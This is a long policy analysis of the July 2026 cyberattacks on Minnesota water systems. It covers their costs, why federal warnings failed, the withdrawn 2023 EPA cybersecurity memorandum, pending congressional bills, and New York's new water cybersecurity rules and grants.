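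The staff realized someone had hacked the plant after learning that at least four other Minnesota communities had been hit. They isolated the affected system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in about 90 minutes, the mayor said in a statement quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). Meanwhile, residents relied on water stored in the city's tower, and the city asked them to use less. The tower usually holds enough drinking water for two days, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026).

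At FEMA's value of $138 per person, a full day without water would have cost the people of Braham about $235,000. Because of the tower, they lost only a few hours of normal use. Towns build water towers for pressure, peak demand and firefighting, but this one did more to limit the harm than anything on the network. The backup also helped. CISA's advice after the attacks included keeping a clean copy of each controller's program, in case an intruder's password locks the staff out.

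Braham then disconnected the plant from the internet. The mayor said in the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) that staff now have to be in the building to adjust the treatment. The incident lasted 90 minutes, but working without remote access will keep taking up the two employees' time. The mayor added that another employee or new security technology would strain the budget, which relies on state aid that has stayed flat while costs rose.

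Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb of about 80,000, is not a small operator. At about 12:30 on Monday morning, 14 lift stations went offline and two water towers stopped sending pressure readings. Michael Thompson, the public works director, told CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026) that the city cut its systems off from the internet and ran everything by hand. The city therefore caused part of the loss of remote control itself, to stop the attack and keep the intruders from coming back while staff reconfigured the equipment.

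Crews drove to the lift stations and towers to check that they were working. Thompson said that if nobody had noticed, the sewers could have filled until wastewater came up into basements. The city restored the connections by Tuesday afternoon, and the City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026) reported no effect on water levels or quality. Crews were still making manual checks a week later.

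Plymouth had enough people to staff 16 sites starting in the middle of the night. Two people could not have done that, though Braham had far fewer sites to visit. The standard fallback in federal advice is to run a plant by hand, and the cost of doing so depends on how many sites need a person at the same time.

### Who paid

No town, state or federal agency appears to have published what the July attacks cost it, but it is clearer who paid. The towns paid for their own staff, including the extra people Plymouth put on, so the cost fell on customers and local taxpayers. Residents of Braham and Clayton County were also inconvenienced. Minnesota IT Services ran a statewide response, and the FBI, CISA and EPA supplied investigators and advice from their existing budgets. It is unclear whether an insurer would cover any of the cost, partly because of who the attacker may have been.

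Maple Plain's mayor declared a local emergency on 27 July to get resources quickly, and ended it two days later. The declaration activated parts of the city's emergency plans and helped it coordinate with state and federal partners, according to the City of Maple Plain (2026). The city did not say how much it spent.

The closest published cost figures come from a different kind of attack, which hit the main server of the water plant in Arkansas City, Kansas, in September 2024. The city estimated $105,201 for replacement servers, software, licences and technical support, and another $58,550 for costs that included forensic analysis and legal advice, the Cowley Post reported. The plant also needed round-the-clock staffing, with overtime and help from retired operators. Together, the two sums come to nearly $164,000, or about $96 for every resident of Braham. Resetting a few controllers should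 cost much less, but a town that has to replace old controllers or bring in investigators could face a similar bill.

Minnesota had already chosen to pay for part of this through the state. Its first statewide cybersecurity plan pooled nearly $24 million of state and federal money to strengthen more than 3,000 public bodies, according to CBS News' *First statewide cybersecurity plan to take effect Tuesday in Minnesota*. That averages less than $8,000 each. One grant-funded part of the effort gives local bodies monitoring equipment and help responding to incidents, according to Minnesota IT Services' *Whole-of-State Participant Information*. For bigger emergencies, the governor can send the National Guard. He sent it to St. Paul in 2025, when a cyberattack exceeded the city's capacity to respond, according to CBS News' *Gov. Walz activates Minnesota National Guard to aid St. Paul after cyberattack*,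 and later sent 15 Guard specialists to Winona County, according to CBS News' *Minnesota National Guard deployed to help Winona County after cyberattack*.

Paying for responders this way makes sense for small towns, since none of them needs a full-time incident team and the state can keep one for all of them. But in attacks like July's, every victim needs the team on the same day. At 15 specialists per victim, as in Winona County, 30 towns would need 450. The July attacks required far less state help than that, because most of the repair work was disconnecting controllers and restoring their settings, which local staff or contractors could do.

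Free rescue can also weaken a utility's incentive to protect itself. In the Gordon–Loeb example with a 40% yearly chance of attack, a utility that stands to lose $400,000 does best to spend $30,000 a year on security. If state responders cover half of that loss, the best amount drops to about $18,000. This is a reasonable objection to free rescue for a utility with money to spend, but it has little force for one that cannot afford more than $10,000, because that utility will spend $10,000 either way.

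### Why the warnings did not work

The towns had some warning. On 7 April, four federal agencies including the EPA (2026) announced that hackers affiliated with Iran were disrupting control equipment at American water and wastewater systems. The advisory covered Rockwell controllers, and on Wednesday 22 July the agencies added Siemens and Schneider Electric ones. The towns then had two full working days before the weekend of the attack.

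Four days is too short for a water department to redesign its remote access, but the April notice had given more than three months. One obstacle was the limited reach of warnings. Only about 420 water plants belong to WaterISAC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). That is under 1% of community water systems. CISA's bulletins are free and states send out their own warnings, so Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology goes too far in taking the number to mean that hardly anyone in the sector is paying attention to cybersecurity. But those warnings help only if someone at the utility has time to act on them.

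A town that read the whole warning and checked its inventory in April could have concluded in good faith that the warning did not apply. CISA cautioned that cellular modems installed by operators, suppliers or contractors might be missing from a utility's records and routine scans. Contractors also set up the security on many small systems, and some leave the default or a weak password in place.

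The agencies' main advice was to take controllers off the open internet and put any remote access behind a secure gateway, and both steps cost money. The New Ulm Journal (2026) reported from another Minnesota city that doing without remote monitoring would take more employees and consultants, so remote access with steadily updated security is cheaper for most cities. But Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, that he had deliberately left remote technology out of his own system because keeping it secure would cost too much. Many towns seem to have used remote access to save money without paying to secure it, and for years nothing happened to suggest this was a mistake.

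An earlier attack came in November 2023, when hackers got into a controller at a pumping station of the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, in western Pennsylvania, and put an anti-Israel message on it. The device, made by the Israeli firm Unitronics, was connected to the internet with its default password. A group called CyberAv3ngers, tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, claimed the attack. Tenable estimates that the whole campaign affected at least 75 devices in the United States, Israel, Britain and Ireland. Bloomberg Law's *US Tries to Contain Hacking Campaign Targeting Water Systems* (2023) reported that a CISA official said at the time that only a "small number" of American water utilities were affected.

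The 2023 Aliquippa attack and the July 2026 attacks both exploited controllers that anyone could reach and that had weak passwords or none. The 2023 intruders mostly left slogans, while the 2026 attackers took control away from operators and reached more American water systems in less time. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after our water now* (2026) noted that CISA's advice in July was much the same as after Aliquippa. Between the two attacks, no federal rule required towns to follow that advice, because the EPA had withdrawn its attempt at one in 2023.

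The same habits can put new controllers at risk. In April 2026 the internet-scanning company Censys found 3,891 internet-exposed hosts in the United States that identified themselves as Rockwell equipment, a disproportionate share of them on cellular networks. That count covers every industry and does not measure how many hosts were open to attack, but it suggests that the July intruders had many places to look.

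### Was it Iran?

Iran is the main suspect, but the American government has not formally accused it. Several officials told the Washington Post in July that intelligence agencies judged Iran the likely culprit in Minnesota but had not reached a definite conclusion. A WaterISAC memo leaked to Wired included a similar assessment from a Minnesota state intelligence centre. The United States and Iran had been at war since 28 February, and American strikes had recently destroyed an Iranian water facility that supplied more than 20,000 people. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official, said responders should "treat it like it's Iran until proven otherwise".

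President Trump dismissed the idea that Iran was responsible and blamed Minnesota's own officials. Governor Tim Walz blamed Iran for the attacks and Trump for the war. Neither offered evidence. Better reasons for doubt are that investigators had not established that a single actor carried out all the incidents, and that neither Iran nor CyberAv3ngers had claimed them by mid-August. Tenable reports that more than 60 affiliated activist groups have copied the CyberAv3ngers' methods. A copycat attacking in the same month of the war would have left much the same traces. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026) still described the attribution as uncertain in late August.

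The best explanation is still that Iran, or a group acting for it, carried out the attacks. The public case for that rests on anonymous officials, a leaked memo, the timing and a method that needs little skill. National taxpayers have the strongest reason to pay for defense when the attacker is a foreign government. Jen Easterly, who used to run CISA, said in the New York Times that "the threat is geopolitical, while the defense is municipal." But a village with an open controller needs the same repair whoever found it, and a rule that released money only after formal attribution would have made Braham wait for help.

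### Attacking many towns without AI

No public evidence shows that the July intruders used AI. The FBI and CISA do not mention it in their alerts, and the attacks hardly required it. The nearest link is from October 2024, when OpenAI disclosed that CyberAv3ngers, the suspected group, had used ChatGPT to research targets and debug code, but that does not show the group used AI in July. The five agencies' August warning about AI-written attack scripts concerned Siemens controllers, while the FBI had seen only Rockwell controllers in the incidents it described.

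The attacks weaken one argument for thinking small plants are safe, which is that no mass-produced attack would fit each plant's odd mixture of old equipment. Many towns own the same controller, connect it by the same kind of modem and hire contractors who set up one customer much like the next, so one contractor's bad habit can leave all its customers with the same weakness. The FBI found such similarities across several victims and warned that they could let an attacker multiply its successes.

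Being unprofitable to attack did not protect these towns either. The criminals Florêncio and Herley describe have to make a profit on average, but someone who wants to frighten Americans during a war doesn't need Braham to pay, as long as attacking each town costs little enough. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, told McLaughlin that he could not recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once.

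AI might have affected how much harm the attacks did. If the Minnesota intruders used the method the FBI described, which the state has not confirmed, the same changes of address and password stopped a well in Braham and cut off readings in Plymouth. The intruders may not have known in advance which effect the changes would have. To damage a plant deliberately, an attacker has to understand what its controllers do. Intruders had worked this out before July at one victim of the campaign described in the federal advisory, where the FBI found they had disabled safety shutdowns and alarms while the rest of the program ran normally. The FBI also found that intruders in the campaign had falsified the displays operators rely on.

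Doing that by hand at 30 plants would take a lot of skilled work. Claude did some similar work for the intruder at Monterrey, although that intruder never reached the controls. Nobody has yet reported AI being used to tailor attacks to many plants at once. Such an attack would also be harder to recover from. Braham's operator noticed that the well had stopped and went to fix it, but he might have had no reason to look if his screen had shown a false reading.

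## The federal water mandate that was withdrawn

Braham had no federal duty to examine its cyber risks before intruders stopped its well in July 2026. Plymouth and Clayton County did, under a 2018 law that applies to larger water systems. In 2023 EPA tried to have state inspectors check the control equipment at water systems of every size. Three states and two water associations challenged the requirement in court, and EPA withdrew it about seven months after issuing it.

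### A duty to assess

Congress first took up water security in 2002, after the September 2001 attacks, by requiring community water systems serving more than 3,300 people to study their vulnerability to deliberate attack. State agencies received money for security coordinators for a few years. Utilities received no money for repairs and spent mainly on physical security such as fencing, according to *Ensuring The Cybersecurity Of America's Drinking Water Systems* (Tucker-Vogel, 2024), congressional testimony by the head of Kansas's drinking water programme.

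America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 widened the duty. The same systems, almost 9,600 of them, must now assess their risks from natural hazards as well as attacks, and the security of their computers and automated controls. They must also write an emergency plan based on the assessment and review both every five years.

Each utility certifies to EPA that it has done the work but does not send in the assessment. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress worried a national collection of water systems' weaknesses would itself attract hackers. The worry is reasonable, but it means nobody outside the utility looks at the work unless EPA inspects. The law also sets no minimum level of security. A utility could find factory passwords on every pump controller, write a plan for changing them and certify both documents, yet face no legal deadline for changing the passwords.

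Tucker-Vogel cites the reported 2021 intrusion at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida. Investigators learned that the utility had finished its federally required assessment only months earlier. One case can't show that assessments are useless, but it does show that a certificate is weak evidence of how well a plant is defended.

The 2018 law authorised $25 million a year in grants for 2020 and 2021 to help utilities act on the results of their assessments. But authorising a programme only permits Congress to fund it through a separate appropriation, which Congress never made. Ratepayers therefore paid for the assessments and any repairs that followed.

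### The compliance record

Many utilities did not complete even the required paperwork. According to the Congressional Research Service, EPA announced in 2024 that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of the law. Inspectors may start with systems they already suspect, so the share among all 9,600 covered systems could be lower. EPA took at least 100 enforcement actions between 2020 and 2024, or about one for every 96 covered systems, so a utility that skipped the work was unlikely to face one.

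Also in 2024, EPA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, assessed 1,062 systems that each serve at least 50,000 people and found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 (9%) of them. Those 97 systems serve 26.6 million people, more than all of the about 40,000 small community systems combined. They are also among the systems best able to afford a security specialist.

The 70% figure is about failures to meet the law and the 9% figure is about weaknesses in the equipment, so a utility can fail one test and pass the other. Neither figure shows whether the law made water systems safer, because there is no comparable measurement from before 2018. The July attacks don't settle the question either. Intruders got into Plymouth and Clayton County, which were both subject to the duty, but Plymouth was able to run its sites by hand, which is what an emergency plan is for. It is unknown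 whether a plan written to satisfy EPA helped Plymouth do that.

The Gordon–Loeb example also suggests that a duty to assess would achieve little, since better information alone did not close the spending gap in that example.

### The 2023 memorandum

State agencies visit water systems every three or five years to conduct a sanitary survey. The inspector looks at the wells, pumps, tanks and treatment, reviews the monitoring records, and can require the owner to correct deficiencies. On 3 March 2023, EPA told the states in a memorandum that existing regulations required them to evaluate the cybersecurity of operational technology during these surveys or through an equivalent state process.

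The memorandum would have mattered most to small operators. Sanitary surveys apply to all of the nearly 144,000 public water systems, including those at places such as schools and campgrounds, so it would have reached the four-fifths of community systems that the 2018 law exempts. It would also have replaced self-certification with a visit from an inspector who could require repairs.

Inspectors might have asked questions like those in an October 2021 draft list, which state regulators enclosed with one of their letters to EPA. The questions included whether the plant can run if its control system is disabled, whether the utility has a procedure for managing passwords, and whether it cancels a departing employee's remote login. If the operator was unsure or gave a poor answer, the inspector would refer the utility to an expert.

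EPA offered guidance and training, but state regulators complained that neither they nor the utilities had enough money to do the work. States would have had to provide the inspectors' time, and ratepayers would have paid for most of the repairs. A state that refused risked losing federal funds and control of its drinking water programme, according to Regulatory Oversight's *EPA Cybersecurity Rule Challenged by States and Water Systems Associations* (2023), a law firm's summary of the case.

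### The lawsuit

State regulators and utilities objected to the memorandum well before EPA issued it. The Association of State Drinking Water Administrators (ASDWA), which represents the state regulators, objected in September 2021 and wrote five months later that the plan was "not going to work". In January 2023 nine associations of utilities and local officials asked EPA to withdraw the memorandum before it came out, according to ASDWA's *Nine Associations Send Letter to EPA Administrators Requesting Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum* (2023). EPA issued it five weeks later.

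On 17 April 2023, Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa asked the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit to strike down the memorandum. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association joined them. On 12 July the court suspended the requirement while it considered the case, an order that AWWA (2023) described as covering both associations' members nationwide. Radhika Fox, the head of EPA's water office, rescinded the memorandum on 11 October. In *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*, Fox (2023) gave the litigation as the reason, and the court never ruled on whether the memorandum was lawful.

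An American agency may explain an existing rule without consulting anyone, but it normally has to invite public comment before it creates a new one. EPA maintained that it was only explaining an existing rule. The states argued that it had created a new one by stretching the words "equipment" and "operation", which had referred to a physical inspection, to cover computers. They pointed out in their petition, as quoted by the law firm Mitchell Williams (2023), that EPA's 2019 guidance on the surveys did not contain the word "cybersecurity" or "internet". EPA took comments only after publication, according to *State Lawsuit Over New Cyber Rule Tees Up Legality of Federal Policy* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Wiley.

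EPA's claim that the duty was longstanding looks like the weakest part of its case, because the agency spent 18 months preparing to announce it. Issuing a memorandum instead of a formal rule may not even have saved time, since a rule begun in September 2021 could have been well advanced when the court suspended the memorandum.

A formal rule would still have faced the legal objection that Congress had already dealt with water cybersecurity in 2018 and had limited the duty to systems serving more than 3,300 people. The water associations argued that Congress wanted smaller systems to get "assistance, not regulation" from EPA. This is a fairly persuasive reading of the statute. But the assistance in the 2018 law included a grant programme that Congress never funded, so small towns avoided regulation but did not get the grants meant to replace it.

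ASDWA's *Legal Petition for Review Filed by Three State Attorney Generals* (2023) reproduced a statement by Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, that the federal government was raising Iowans' water bills. EPA's position, MeriTalk reported, was that utilities could adopt most good practices at minimal cost. Tucker-Vogel's testimony to Congress supports both claims. She said that adding a second step to a login is cheap, but that replacing an outdated operating system can mean buying new controllers for the whole treatment and distribution system. The cost to utilities would have depended on which of these the inspectors demanded, and a list limited to passwords and old logins would have been far easier to defend on cost.

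State regulators said that their inspectors know how to review monitoring data and examine physical equipment, and that a few training sessions would not make them security experts. Many utilities' computers are linked to the city government's network, where a water inspector has no authority. Threats also change faster than the three to five years between inspections. States worried about who would be liable if hackers struck soon after a plant passed inspection. Water associations feared that unqualified inspectors would record serious deficiencies where there were none and give utilities bad advice, according to Water Finance & Management's *Water sector groups oppose EPA's plans for cyber audits in sanitary surveys*.

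Survey results are public records in many states, so the inspections could also have produced a list of the easiest targets. Kansas avoids this problem in its own programme because the state's open records law does not apply to the data. The programme began with outreach to operators in January 2024. It uses a short survey to identify systems with operational technology, then requires an assessment from each of them every year. The state or CISA then helps the utilities with the weaknesses they report.

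The objection that inspectors lack expertise is strong if they have to judge a network's design, but much weaker if they only ask the simple questions on the draft list. An inspector doesn't need to be an expert to ask whether old logins still work. In a statement issued a week after the withdrawal, AWWA (2023) manager Kevin Morley discussed two recent incidents at water utilities in California and Kansas, where former employees and contractors had manipulated controls with logins that the utilities should have cancelled. He called the incidents preventable.

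If the requirement had survived and states had kept to a three-year cycle, inspectors would have asked most community water systems these questions by spring 2026, a few months before the July attacks. It is hard to say how many open controllers they would have found, since some operators may not have known about every modem on their network.

### What EPA cannot require

After the withdrawal, EPA could only encourage states to make the checks voluntarily. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in August 2024 that EPA examine whether its legal powers were sufficient. EPA concluded that they were not. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), testimony by a GAO director, reports that EPA found no requirement for wastewater systems or small drinking water systems to assess their cyber risks, and significant limits on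 its authority to close those gaps. EPA's conclusion comes close to conceding what the states had argued about small systems, though it is not a court ruling, and an agency that wants new powers has some reason to stress the limits of its old ones.

The country has about 16,500 wastewater systems. The drinking water law that required Plymouth to assess its water supply did not cover the city's lift stations, because they are part of the sewer system.

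Exempting small drinking water systems lets EPA protect the most people per inspection, but it leaves out the towns that a hostile government might target as the worst defended. Simply extending the 2018 duty to small systems would probably produce 40,000 more certificates, and many of those systems may not need one. Tucker-Vogel told Congress that some small systems rely on pressure alone and have no internet connection, and that nobody knows how many.

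In February 2022, the state regulators had sent EPA a cheaper plan for assessing small systems. States would ask each small system whether it has a computerised control system and whether anyone, including a supplier, can reach it remotely. A qualified outside body would assess those that answered yes to either question, and federal experts would inspect a selection of systems each year. The regulators thought this could all be done in a year or two, but acknowledged that such arrangements would need significant federal resources. EPA did not take up the plan.

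### Three bills from the 119th Congress

Since the July attacks, attention has turned to Congress, where three proposals differ most in who would pay.

| Bill | Who would set requirements | Who would pay | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water Cyber Shield Act | EPA, by regulation | Federal taxpayers, up to $300 million a year for drinking water, and ratepayers for the rest | Senator Adam Schiff put it forward after the July 2026 warnings |
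| Water Risk and Resilience Organization Establishment Act (H.R. 2594) | An industry-run body under EPA oversight | Federal taxpayers, $10 million towards the body itself, and ratepayers for compliance | Went to two House committees in April 2025 |
| Water Resources Development Act (S. 4949) | Nobody, as its cybersecurity provisions are voluntary | Federal taxpayers, through grants | A Senate committee approved it in July 2026 |

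Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026), addresses the 2023 objections almost one by one. It would give EPA explicit authority and require it to set baseline standards through a formal rulemaking, with standards allowed to vary by system size. EPA would enforce them unless a state showed it had the expertise to take over. Utilities would have to submit the cybersecurity parts of their assessments, which would be exempt from public records laws. The bill would keep the 3,300 threshold for assessments but apply the baseline standards to public water systems of any size that use operational technology. Wastewater plants serving 10,000 people or fewer would remain exempt.

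Senator Schiff's office's *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026) describes the bill as "not an unfunded mandate" and lists a further $300 million for wastewater. The $300 million for drinking water would be available in each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032. Spread evenly over the 49,500 community water systems, that is about $6,000 each a year. It could instead buy the illustrative $40,000 security package for 7,500 systems a year, fewer than a fifth of the small ones. The bill directs states to put the neediest systems first, which would help.

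Schiff's office says the money would go through the state revolving fund for drinking water, which mainly provides subsidised loans. A town that borrowed to replace its controllers would have to repay the loan from water rates, so its customers would eventually pay for some of what looks like federal spending, though at a lower interest rate. The $300 million is an authorisation, like the $25 million a year in the 2018 law.

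AWWA (2026) prefers the industry-run body, which EPA would certify to write and enforce cybersecurity requirements, much as the power industry's own reliability body does under a federal regulator. People who run water plants know more than EPA does about which requirements are workable. They also have an interest in keeping the requirements cheap, and it is uncertain how well EPA's oversight would correct for that. The Congressional Research Service adds that the power industry had decades of practice with voluntary standards before Congress made them compulsory in 2005, and that the water sector lacks this experience.

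The bill's $10 million would support the organisation, not the utilities that have to meet its requirements. This may not matter much for a city, but a village that could not afford the standard would be in violation. The threat of a fine works on a board that has the money to comply but would rather spend it on something else. When customers own a utility that cannot afford to comply, an unfunded mandate is hard to enforce because any fine would come from the same ratepayers who could not pay for the security.

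The Water Resources Development Act avoids the difficulty by requiring nothing of utilities. WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026) reports that the Senate's environment committee approved the bill unanimously. It would let a resilience programme that now covers natural hazards, which appears to be the one for small and disadvantaged communities, pay for cybersecurity too, at $25 million a year from 2027 to 2030. That would pay for 625 of the $40,000 packages a year if none of the money went to natural hazards. The bill also provides for training, grants for digital infrastructure and wastewater cybersecurity, support for joining WaterISAC, and a report to Congress on the sector's cybersecurity within three years.

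Utilities would not have to apply for any of this. A department with two employees may not have time to write an application, and the towns that do apply may be those already attentive to cybersecurity. The existing grant programme closest to the bill's proposal is limited to systems serving 10,000 people or more. Congress has funded it only since fiscal 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's latest account.

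Only Schiff's bill combines a standard, an inspector and money. It would also require EPA to measure the sector's progress against set metrics at least every four years. EPA has no such metrics now. Hinchman told Congress that the agency's January 2025 plan for the sector described success only in broad, qualitative terms.

States can act without waiting for Congress, as New York has. None of the three federal bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. The proposal for an industry-run body has already been reintroduced once, after an April 2024 version lapsed with the previous Congress.

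## New York's water rules and their price

In March 2026, New York adopted cybersecurity standards for drinking water and sewage systems that state officials call the first of their kind in the country, as Heyward reported in *New York awards $9M to protect water systems* (2026). Michaela Lee, the state's acting chief cyber officer, said New York could not wait for "stalled federal mandates while cyber threats intensify", according to The Record's *New York cyber regulations for water organizations to take effect in 2027*. The state had also published estimates of what the rules would cost, which can be used to work out how a mandate might affect a small town's water bills.

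### Who has to do what

The Department of Health's rule covers community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, the same threshold Congress set in 2018. *New York's New Water Systems and Public Utilities Cybersecurity Regulations* (Copeland, Spencer and Ryan, 2026) summarises the duties. Each system must analyse its own weaknesses at least once a year, and again within 30 days of a major change to its infrastructure. It must run a security programme based on that analysis and keep a plan for responding to an attack. It must report an attack to the department within 24 hours of discovering it, and a weakness within 48 hours. It must begin or finish fixing the weakness within 120 days. Operators need an hour of basic training.

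Systems serving more than 50,000 people must also monitor and log network activity, and appoint a qualified person to run the security programme and report to the governing board every year. The requirements to train staff and report attacks already apply. Systems have until 1 January 2027 to meet the rest.

Sewage plants come under a separate rule from the Department of Environmental Conservation, and its main requirements apply to publicly owned plants of any size. New York Rural Water Association's *New Cybersecurity Requirements* gives 11 March 2027 as the date for most of them. The association's copy of the text, *6 NYCRR Part 750 Cybersecurity Amendments*, is more specific about equipment than the federal water law. Plants may not use factory-set passwords, and anyone who logs in to the control equipment remotely must pass a second check besides the password. Each plant must list its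 networked control equipment and note which items can be reached from outside. It must also separate the controls from office computers and the internet, or secure any connections it needs to keep. Plants designed for at least 10 million gallons a day, roughly the sewage of 100,000 people, must also monitor their networks.

These requirements closely fit the way the July attacks happened. A plant that lists everything reachable from outside should find the kind of cellular modem that let the intruders in, but only if someone inspects the sites in person, because the plant's records may omit modems that contractors installed.

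A town of Braham's size, about 1,700 people, is below New York's drinking water threshold, so the state's rule would not have protected the well that intruders stopped there. If the same town owned a sewage plant, it would have to meet all of the wastewater rule except the monitoring requirement. The difference probably exists because the Department of Environmental Conservation was able to attach its requirements to discharge permits, which plants of every size hold. Two employees who have to change the passwords at the sewage plant may well change them at the drinking water system too, but the state would not check.

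Drinking water systems might also avoid the duties through an exemption. The Record's *New York unveils new cyber regulations, $2.5 million grant program* reported that the 2025 proposal exempted systems whose control equipment has no connection to office computers or outside networks, and systems where an attack would pose little risk to public health. Copeland and colleagues mention neither exemption in their summary of the adopted rule. Exempting unconnected systems makes sense because intruders cannot reach them over the internet. It also gives towns a reason to disconnect equipment they don't need online. A well with a cellular modem would not qualify. The low-risk exemption is vaguer, and a utility that wants to save money has a reason to judge its own risk low.

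Sewage plants get a narrower exemption, from monitoring only. It covers plants that have no outside connections or connect only through one-way devices, which send alarms out but block incoming commands. Such a device would let a town keep its low-level alarms while preventing a stranger from switching off a pump remotely, though staff could no longer control the pump remotely either.

### Who signs

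New York's wastewater rule, like the 2018 federal law, lets utilities certify their own compliance, but it carries a stronger penalty. Starting in 2027, each town with a sewage plant must certify by 28 March each year, "under penalty of law", that the plant complies. The town's chief executive or ranking elected official must make the certification or appoint an executive-level official to do it. Knowingly false statements can bring fines and imprisonment. This might matter because a mayor who must sign a certificate has a personal reason to ask whether the work is done.

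However, the signer only has to ask the people who run the system and report what they believe, so a mayor whose staff had never heard of a contractor's modem could sign honestly. The first certificates are also due only 17 days after the requirements take effect, so a plant that starts late will have little time to find its mistakes.

For drinking water, Copeland and colleagues describe a certificate only for systems serving more than 50,000 people, once every five years. A town of 10,000 must still analyse its weaknesses and report the serious ones, and the state will rely heavily on the town to do so.

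### What the state expects it to cost

The state's cost estimates date from the 2025 proposal. The Record reported that a drinking water system serving between 3,300 and 50,000 people would spend up to $150,000 a year on cybersecurity, and a larger one up to $5 million. Officials also estimated that an inventory of computer equipment would cost a smaller system up to about $25,000 and a larger one up to $135,000, and that the logging equipment larger systems need would cost up to $54,000.

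The state does not appear to have revised these figures when it adopted the rules. The governor's March announcement, which Orleans Hub published as *Governor announces new cybersecurity regs and grants for water systems in NYS* (2026), called the standards "cost-balanced" but gave no estimate of the cost to utilities. The duties changed little from the proposal to the adopted rules, which keep the same population thresholds, yearly analysis and 48-hour deadline. The proposal would have required large systems to have a "qualified executive" for cybersecurity, according to *Understanding New York's Proposed Cybersecurity Rules for Water and Wastewater Utilities*, a guide by the security consultancy Natsar. The adopted rule requires a qualified individual instead, which could save large systems some money but doesn't affect small ones.

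A household in a small town would pay far more than one in a city. The table assumes 2.5 people per household and spending at the state's ceiling.

| System | People served | Households | State's ceiling per year | Cost per household per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest town covered | 3,300 | 1,320 | $150,000 | $114 |
| Mid-sized town | 10,000 | 4,000 | $150,000 | $37.50 |
| City at the top of the middle tier | 50,000 | 20,000 | $150,000 | $7.50 |
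| Suffolk County Water Authority | 1.2 million | 480,000 | $5 million | about $10 |

These figures are maximums, and most systems should pay less. Many already do some of what the rules require, and a town of 3,300 has fewer sites to protect than a city of 50,000, although the state gave both the same maximum. But even if the town spent only $50,000 a year, a third of the maximum, each household would pay about $38, five times what a household in the city would pay if the city spent the full $150,000.

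At FEMA's rate, a week without water costs a town of 3,300 about $3.2 million. Counting everyone's losses, spending the $150,000 ceiling there would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of such a week by about 4.7 percentage points. A city of 50,000 would need a cut of only 0.3 points. A town as small as Braham would need a cut of 9 points, which is a lot to expect even after Braham's own 90-minute outage in July.

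So there is a decent case for exempting very small towns from the whole package, but a much weaker one for exempting them from its cheapest parts. If a town of 1,700 could change its factory passwords and take its modems off the open internet for $5,000, the work would need to cut the yearly chance of a week-long outage by 0.3 percentage points to pay for itself. New York applies that sort of requirement to a village's sewage plant and could have applied it to the village's wells.

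According to the proposal, the state has 318 publicly owned water systems that each serve more than 3,300 people, with 37 in the largest tier and 281 in the middle one. If all 281 spent the maximum, the total would be about $42 million a year. The 37 large systems could add up to $185 million, but that is even less realistic, because a city of 60,000 won't spend as much as a supplier to a million people. The tiers also follow the drinking water rule, so a town's sewage plant costs would be extra, minus whatever the two systems can share.

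### What utilities objected to

Several utilities told the state they were worried about the cost and the extra work for already overworked employees. Officials said most systems supported the requirements, since many had already put some of them in place. That is the state's own account of its meetings with the industry, and the utilities that have already done the work have the least reason to object.

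The state acknowledged that its grants "will likely not cover the full costs of these cybersecurity programs" and that the remainder "may be borne by ratepayers or taxpayers". It pointed to the grants and to free or low-cost services as a partial answer. The wastewater rule reduces the extra work somewhat. Plants can keep their existing emergency plans if these meet certain conditions, or fill in free EPA templates. The new training, two to four hours depending on the grade of licence, counts towards the hours that operators already need to renew their licences. The state said total training hours would not rise, according to StateScoop's *New York boosts funding for water cybersecurity grants*. Writing the plans still takes time, which a department of two people must take from running the plant.

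HackerOne (2025), a company that helps organisations take in reports of security flaws from outside researchers, objected to the 48-hour deadline for reporting weaknesses. It argued that telling the state about a weakness before anyone has fixed it creates security risks. Congress had a similar worry when it chose not to collect utilities' assessments in one place. New York kept the deadline but changed its freedom of information rules so that agencies can withhold confidential information about cybersecurity incidents. That change does not protect the records if someone breaks into the department that holds them. But collecting the reports lets the department see when several towns report the same flaw in the same week, which no single town could see, and warn the others.

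New York's rules were less vulnerable to the procedural argument that three states had used against EPA's memorandum, because the state published both proposals and took comments for about two months before adopting them. When The Record asked Colin Ahern, then the state's chief cyber officer, whether he expected a similar lawsuit, he pointed to that process. AWWA's Kevin Morley declined to comment on New York's proposal but said the earlier case was about the process, not the aim.

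### The grants

When the state adopted the rules, it offered $2.5 million through a programme called SECURE. A municipality could get up to $50,000 to assess its systems and up to $100,000 to improve them. The money would have covered full grants for 16 towns, and both sewage plants and the 281 middle-tier water systems were competing for it. StateScoop reported that the funding fell short of what interested utilities wanted.

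Applications closed on 15 May. On 3 August, a week after the attacks in Minnesota, Governor Kathy Hochul announced awards of more than $9 million to 153 projects. Her office did not immediately tell StateScoop why the total had more than tripled, but the announcement cited the attacks. Attacks on other states seem to have been enough to raise the budget. Henry Kreymborg, who runs computer systems for the Long Island town of Riverhead, said that for lawmakers the danger "only becomes clear when you hear about a couple of breaches" (Bonilla and Ostapiuk, *Long Island water districts prepare for cyberattacks*, 2026).

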